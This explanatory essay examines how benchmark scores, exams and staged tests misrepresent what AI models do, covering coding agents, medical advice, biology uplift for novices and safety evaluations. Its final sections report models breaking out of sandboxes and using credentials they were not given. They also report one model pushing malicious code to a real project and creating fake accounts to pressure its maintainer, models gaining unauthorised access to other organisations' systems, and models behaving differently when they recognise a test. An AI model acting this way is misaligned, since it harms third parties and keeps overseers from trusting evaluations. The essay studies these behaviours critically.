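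Acceptance is only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' pull requests meant to make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of speed, and most of the tests that maintainers merged with these fixes also passed on the old, slow code. Reviewers' standards may also be falling. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects where no agents were active, so agents do not seem to be the direct cause. But if reviewers now accept changes they would have sent back in 2024, a rising acceptance rate may not mean better code.

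### Whether developers save time

A randomised trial can test the last item in the chain directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects where they had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid the use of AI, and the developers recorded how long they took. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

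Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted even larger savings. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the slowdown was not apparent from either the benchmark or the developers' own impressions.

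Becker and colleagues warn against generalising their result to other settings. The developers in the study knew their code extremely well, which left less for a model to add, and their projects had strict standards. The study also used models from early 2025, which are now several generations old.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). But in a February update, METR (2026) calls its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect on these developers.

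The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI shortens 40% of them by 60% and the rest by 5%. The average saving is 27%, but if developers submit only the tasks on which AI helps little, the trial will find a saving of 5%. The trial had been a direct test, but it became a proxy because its tasks no longer represented the developers' work. Some developers also ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers time by early 2026, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much.

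A fixed task avoids this kind of selection. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it does not show how much time either saves compared with working alone.

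Even when developers save time, their employer may not get much more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity more than output. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. Agents can therefore shift work from the developer who writes a change to the person who reviews it, which fits what METR's maintainers found.

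Time saved is also a proxy for the value of the work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart hardly matters to the project. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) doubts even the lower figures because participants in the 2025 trial had been so wrong about their own speed.

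### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the agent's instructions describe only one.

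OpenAI picked tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 tasks behind that figure make up 16% of the 500. An agent that solved every other task and none of those would score about 84%, which left little room for honest improvement on the best score at the time, 80.9%.

To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

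The two faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A test that nobody could pass from the description alone rewards a model for having seen the answer. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark rather than more skill.

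OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score, so its conclusion that gains no longer reflect real improvement goes somewhat beyond its evidence. It also had a commercial interest, because Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But others have reached similar conclusions about the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

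### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, of which 731 are public. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. It attributes the faults to the use of tests from pull requests, which developers wrote to check one particular change and never meant as a standard for every possible solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

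*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a repaired version of the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspect tasks. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. When an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone. The team also cut off internet access, after one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

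| System | All 642 tasks | 51 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The two strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, so most of their failures on the old version came from faults in the benchmark. The repairs do not rule out memorisation, because the projects and their fixes were public before the developers trained these models.

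### Whether repair brings a benchmark closer to the criterion

Repairing the tests makes passing them better evidence that code is correct. It doesn't make correctness better evidence that the code will be accepted or save time, and some repairs may make the tasks less like real work. In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", so agents that followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app" failed. The engineers added an instruction to remove the ending, and all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared then solved the task. The new grade is fairer, but people who report bugs often leave out such details, and part of a developer's job is to find out what the maintainers want by reading the surrounding code or asking. An agent that does well when given every detail may still be poor at this.

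SWE-Bench Pro V2 is therefore close to a direct test of whether an agent can carry out a fully specified change. It is also a cleaner indicator of whether the agent would be useful to a project, but still only an indicator. Measuring usefulness more directly would require different evidence, such as maintainers' reviews after the agent has had a chance to revise. Such reviews are much more expensive than running tests, and reviewers are not always consistent, as METR's 68% figure shows.

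Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks, so it will usually write working code for well-described changes to projects like these. That score alone does not establish that it is better than Fable 5.1, which solved only two fewer. It also can't be used to work out how many of its changes maintainers would merge, because the newest model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of passing changes good enough to merge may have risen a great deal since then. A company that wants to know whether the agent saves time would do better to try it on a random half of its own tasks and count the hours spent reviewing changes as well as writing them.

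## Test scores read as predictions of what people can do with a model's help

People who use an AI model usually still do part of the work themselves. A patient has to describe the symptoms and decide whether to call an ambulance, and a biologist has to handle the cells. The relevant measure is therefore *uplift*, the difference between what people achieve with a model and what similar people achieve without it. A model's test score leaves out both the person's part of the work and this comparison, and the trials with software developers have already shown how misleading that can be.

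Researchers have also measured uplift in medical advice and laboratory biology. High scores on medical exams seem like good news because they suggest that a chatbot could advise patients, but high scores on biology tests are more worrying because they suggest that it could help somebody make a biological weapon. In both fields, people achieved less with a model's help than the scores suggested, but a hospital choosing a chatbot should react to this differently from a government guarding against an attack.

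### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people decide what to do about their symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that Adam Mahdi, the paper's senior author, had suspected that clean, straightforward medical questions were a poor proxy.

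Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the patient might have. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to respond as though they had faced the problem at home. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

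| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

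People without a model did better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the people without one did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which matters more to a patient. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for guessing.

The models lost much of their advantage during the conversation. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People also had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions on participants' final lists. Picking from the suggestions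 at random would have been almost as good. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether the models' scores on exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

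A simulated patient is closer to real use than an exam, so the researchers also had a second language model play the participant in 300 conversations. These simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real ones, and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated participants chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Their success only weakly predicted real people's success at choosing an action, and did not predict real people's success at naming conditions. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, so a modest relationship is still possible, but a developer could hardly have relied on the simulation to find the scenarios where people would go wrong.

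The trial itself differs from real practice. Participants earned £2.25 for acting out an illness, whereas a real patient feels the headache and has every reason to describe it fully, though perhaps while frightened. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether people using them will also do better. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the trial still shows that testing the models with exam questions and simulated patients did not reveal the problem.

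### Why a written case is easier than a patient

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a well-written case the "preformulation gap", which doctors close by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnoses in 66 cases. A model given a test case that already contains the relevant facts therefore skips much of a doctor's work, and even if it scores well, it may not ask the right questions.

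Microsoft's SDBench, introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), tests some of this missing work. The doctor or AI system must ask questions and order tests, and can revise the diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports on a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

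This is much better evidence about diagnosis than an exam score, because a system that fails to ask for a crucial test result will not get it. But the system got its information from a case file, while a real patient may forget when the pain began and may have to decide which of two suggestions to believe. People in the Oxford trial lost information at those points. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they could consult in a hospital. The study supports the claim that the system diagnoses simulated cases better than a physician working alone, but it does not show whether patients who use it would be better off.

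Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. That would test whether the system can get the facts from real people. It would take a further comparison, with patients who did not use the system, to show whether those who did then take the right action and recover sooner.

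### Novices with models on written biology tests

Biosecurity researchers worry that models could give untrained people expertise that once took years to acquire. One of the best-known tests of this is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology experiments. The leading model in the original study outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialties. As in medicine, we can't infer from a model's score what a novice could do with its help.

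*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices. ("Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computer task each, under one of those two conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

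Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper says they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The low starting point also makes any ratio look large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, respondents must pick every correct statement from a list of at least four, so guessing would be right at most about 6% of the time. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. Those with models scored 27.7%, above the 22.2% scored by experts who had no models and at most half an hour per question.

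This is real uplift, and on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models outscored the experts. But the format suits the models, because the task is to produce an answer, which a participant can copy from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that models working alone often beat the people using them. Uplift disappeared on the one benchmark where both groups received the key scientific paper in advance (53% with models, 58% without), although an omitted instruction and some refusals by the models complicate that result. Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When those using models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

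### Novices with models in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reports a trial in which novices did laboratory work by hand. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

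The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, written | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, written | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Cell culture, laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
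| All three core tasks, laboratory | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues' study and the last two from the laboratory trial. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the contrast cannot be attributed entirely to working by hand.

The last row leaves open whether the models helped. There were only nine completions in total, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the control group's rate of 6.6%, the share of novices who would finish with a model's help could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

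The other results lean towards a modest benefit. More people with models succeeded at growing cells, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059 on a one-sided test for a benefit). Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% with models against 62.5% without, and significant on the same test. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

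Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the results of every task. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The interval makes a large average effect unlikely, but it easily includes a doubling and also includes a small harm.

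One possible reason the written uplift shrank is that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical terms. Another is that some of the skill is easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Among people with models, neither the amount of text exchanged nor the number of photographs uploaded predicted success at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, these people came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

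None of this measures the worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and kept the tasks separate, which made success easier than in reality. On the other hand, someone with a serious purpose could take longer than eight weeks, get more practice with the models, or already have some training. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and the models are all now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

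### How an overstated danger can justify precaution

A high score on a written biology test is weak evidence that a model would help a novice in the laboratory. A low score is fairly strong evidence that it would not, because a model that cannot answer questions about experiments is unlikely to be much help in doing them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five models would give novices substantial help in the laboratory. Of those models, 95% score high on the written test, as do half of the models that would not help. About 32% of the high-scoring models would then help, compared with about 2% of the low-scoring ones. A high score raises the probability that a model would help from 20% to 32%, which is far from showing that the model is dangerous, but it removes the reassurance that a low score would have given.

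A college and a developer could reasonably act on that 32% in opposite ways. The college wants a model to teach novices laboratory work. A subscription costs 1 unit and is worth 2 if the model really helps, so the expected benefit is 0.32 × 2 = 0.64, which is less than the cost, and the college should not buy it. The model's developer is considering safeguards that also cost 1 unit. If the model helps novices, misuse will cause an expected 50 units of harm, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. Their expected benefit is 0.32 × 25 = 8, so the developer should adopt them.

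| Decision | Probability needed | After a high score (32%) | After a low score (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College buys the model as a tutor | 50% | No | No |
| Developer adds safeguards | 4% | Yes | No |

A proxy that overstates what the model can do leads the college to waste money and the developer to add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. The developer's mistake is tolerable if the alternative is a small chance of an epidemic, but the developer still needs the proxy to be informative. If every model scored high whether or not it could help, the score would not change the probability.

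The argument also depends on the safeguards working. If they prevented only 2% of the harm, their expected benefit would fall to 0.32, less than they cost. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models did not report any difficulty getting past safeguards. This does not show that the safeguards failed nine times out of ten, because people do not mention every refusal, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model with the strictest protections in the study. Still, it is a reason to test safeguards as carefully as the models.

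A fair objection to this method is that a large enough harm in the calculation would justify almost any restriction, even if the harm is very unlikely. The figure of 50 units is also a guess. Safeguards also harm people, as when a filter blocks a vaccine researcher's ordinary question. The objection is stronger against measures that are expensive or hard to reverse than against a filter on a narrow set of topics, which a developer can loosen when better evidence arrives.

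### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic acted on such evidence without overstating it when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's own trials with novices, which found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons and contributed to the decision. Such trials had been very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for dangerous capability, as it had for earlier models, but it did not say that the model had crossed it.

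Other developers made similar decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes them in the same terms, saying that companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

"We cannot rule it out" is a statement about the tests, but readers easily mistake it for one about the model. It does not mean that the danger is probable, nor does it show that the developer looked hard and found nothing, since a company that ran no tests could truthfully say it too. The phrase is informative only if the developer also explains which result would have ruled the danger out and how likely a harmless model was to get that result.

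The main question is who has to produce the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments and developers must either demonstrate that deployed models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or adopt much stronger guardrails. This view puts the burden of proof on the developer. Someone who wanted proof of danger first could point to the laboratory trial's result of 5.2% against 6.6%, but the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is too weak to support that argument. The trial does make a very large average effect in mid-2025 unlikely, which is a reason to keep precautions proportionate.

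In medicine, by contrast, the danger lies in trusting a high score. Mahdi compares chatbots to new medicines, which need clinical trials, and says that developers and regulators "cannot rely on standardised tests alone" (mivision, 2026). Drug regulators learned the same lesson from surrogate endpoints. A health service should therefore want a trial with patients before it offers a chatbot as the first point of contact, however well the chatbot does on exams. The same reasoning does not support stopping people from asking a chatbot at home. The alternative there is usually a search engine, and in the Oxford trial people with a model chose the right action about as often as people without one.

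## Safety tests for behaviour that cannot be tested directly

A hospital can try out a chatbot with real patients before relying on it. AI developers have no comparable way to test whether a model will behave well when the stakes are real and it believes nobody is checking. They would have to give it control of something important, such as a bank's computer network, and a real opportunity to do serious damage. An unsafe model could then cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

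Developers therefore use staged scenarios. A researcher gives the model a task in a simulated workplace or network, includes an opportunity to do something it should not, such as using a password nobody gave it, and records what it does. The result can mislead because the scenario may differ from real use and the model may recognise it as a test.

### How staged scenarios differ from real use

Researchers design scenarios to make bad behaviour common enough to count, so failure rates are usually much higher than in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when the company monitored its own staff's use of the model, the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, but in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one staged test, the earlier Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 39% of scenarios. The models and behaviours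 differ, but the contrast shows why a staged failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in daily use. Comparing two models on the same scenarios is more informative, as long as the scenarios resemble the real situations that matter.

A model's ability to recognise a test is called *evaluation awareness*. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such recognition significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it recognised a test, so a count of such statements probably underestimates evaluation awareness.

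More realistic scenarios should help with both problems, but they cannot eliminate the second. A model that is often given realistic tests may also mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in 2026.

### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included a suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

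The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of the same model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

Better training may have taught the new model to respect limits everywhere, in which case it is about 13 times less likely than Mythos 5 to overstep in situations like these. Or training may have improved its behaviour only in scenarios like the tested ones. This would be a form of Goodhart's law, a risk in training that Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The model may also behave well because it recognises the test. The lower rate would then show that it can tell what its developers want and do it, but not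 that it would do the same when it thought the situation was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because of evaluation awareness.

We can work out how much recognition it would take to explain the fall. Suppose the model recognises a share *s* of the scenarios and never oversteps in those. If it oversteps in a share *b* of the others, the measured rate is (1 − *s*) × *b*. Setting this equal to 3.1% gives *b* for any value of *s*:

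| Scenarios the model recognises | Rate of overstepping in the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

Assuming that recognising a scenario as a test can only improve a model's behaviour, recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the new model recognised at least 92% of the scenarios and behaved almost perfectly in those. If it recognised fewer, at least some of the improvement is real.

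The 43% row corresponds to a measurement by Anthropic, described in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The company examined transcripts of its automated behavioural audit, a large set of staged conversations and tasks. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

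If that 43% also applied in the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 would overstep in at most 5.4% of the scenarios it did not recognise as tests, still about a seventh of the rate for Mythos 5. If AISI's 96% applied instead, the figure could be between zero and 78%, and the test would be almost no guide to behaviour in unrecognised situations. Neither percentage comes from the sandbox scenarios. They also measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. The 43% seems more suitable for this calculation because it counts cases in which awareness affected a choice. Opus 5.5 also had nearly the same sandbox result as Mythos 5.2, although it showed less awareness in the audit. A large part of the improvement is therefore probably real, at least for scenarios of this kind, but the published figures do not prove it.

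Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A person who shoots someone in a video game has done nothing wrong, and a model that believes a network is imaginary may likewise take risks it would otherwise avoid. If Mythos 5 often reasoned this way in the sandbox, the 39% figure overstates how often it would overstep when it believed the consequences were real, and the true improvement is smaller than it looks.

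### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The writer cheema calls this consistency *evaluation invariance*. If a model had it, recognising 96% of tests would do no harm, because the model would behave the same way outside them. How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour therefore matters more than how often the model recognises one. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect.

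Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the same scenarios again. This is better than comparing the scenarios it recognised with those it did not, because the recognised ones may be cruder or involve more obvious wrongdoing, and the model might have behaved well in them anyway. When Anthropic ran this experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse, and with Claude Opus 4.7 deception rose by more than it had in earlier models. So recognition had made those models look somewhat better than they were. The size of the effect is uncertain, because suppressing one representation may disturb others and harm behaviour for unrelated reasons. It also appears to differ between models, so results from April 2026 are a poor substitute for measuring it in Mythos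 5.2.

### Tests that reached real people

In 2026 several tests turned out to have real consequences, which made them partly direct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one from July, in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, which AISI allowed as standard at the time, and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that the attempt did no real harm.

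The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation to test how far this belief excused the model's behaviour. They found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

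Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in tests built by an outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The consequences were real, but the models had good reason to think otherwise, so these cases are weaker evidence about what a model does when it knows that people could get hurt. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

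The incidents give some support to staged testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both faults. The tests had therefore found the right kinds of failure, but they were less successful at showing how serious the failures could become, since Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk after the incidents.

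### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many safety tests are ordinary benchmarks with fixed questions, and even before evaluation awareness became common, a better score on these did not always mean a safer model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) reduced models' results on general capability benchmarks to a single score and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. A developer could therefore report a better safety score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety.

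Suppose a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and a new model's capability is one standard deviation higher than its predecessor's. Its safety score should rise by about 0.8 standard deviations from the capability gain alone (*rz*, the correlation multiplied by the gain). If the score rises by a full standard deviation, only the remaining 0.2 could be evidence of progress specific to safety.

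The extra capability may still make a model safer in some ways. A model with more medical knowledge gives fewer dangerous answers about doses, and patients benefit even if the improvement didn't come from safety work. The objection is stronger when someone uses the score as evidence of how the model would behave unobserved, because a model that can identify the acceptable answer may not act on it.

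Desai and colleagues later compared 48 benchmarks and found that many safety benchmarks with the same label did not agree with one another, so their construct validity is doubtful whether or not they track capability. Staged behavioural tests seem to track capability less closely. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1, the more capable model, showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5. But cheema attributes the rise in evaluation awareness to the general growth in models' capabilities, so a more capable model may get a better result because it is more likely to recognise the test.

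### Why failing supports more than passing

Developers do act on bad test results. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Nobody knows what the model would have done after release, so the decision does not prove that the tests were right. But OpenAI evidently considered the results strong enough to justify the expense of delaying a flagship product.

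A good result would have supported a weaker conclusion, because an unsafe model can pass if the scenarios do not trigger unsafe behaviour, if it recognises them as tests, or if it behaves well by chance. There are fewer ways for a safe model to fail, though it may misunderstand a task or treat an obviously fictional scenario as a game.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five models would do something seriously harmful when unobserved, and that 2% of safe models fail a staged test. The table shows how much evaluators can learn from a result, depending on how often the test catches unsafe models.

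| Unsafe models that fail | Chance a model is unsafe after failing | Chance it is unsafe after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 1% |
| 40% | 83% | 13% |
| 5% | 38% | 19.5% |

When the test catches 40% of unsafe models, failing raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 20% to 83%, while passing lowers it only to 13%. If models recognise the test and the catch rate falls to 5%, a pass is almost no evidence of safety. A failure still nearly doubles that probability, but it is weaker evidence than before because most models that fail are now safe.

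The written biology tests had the opposite asymmetry. A model that could help a novice would rarely get a low score on them, whereas an unsafe model can behave as well as a safe one in a staged scenario.

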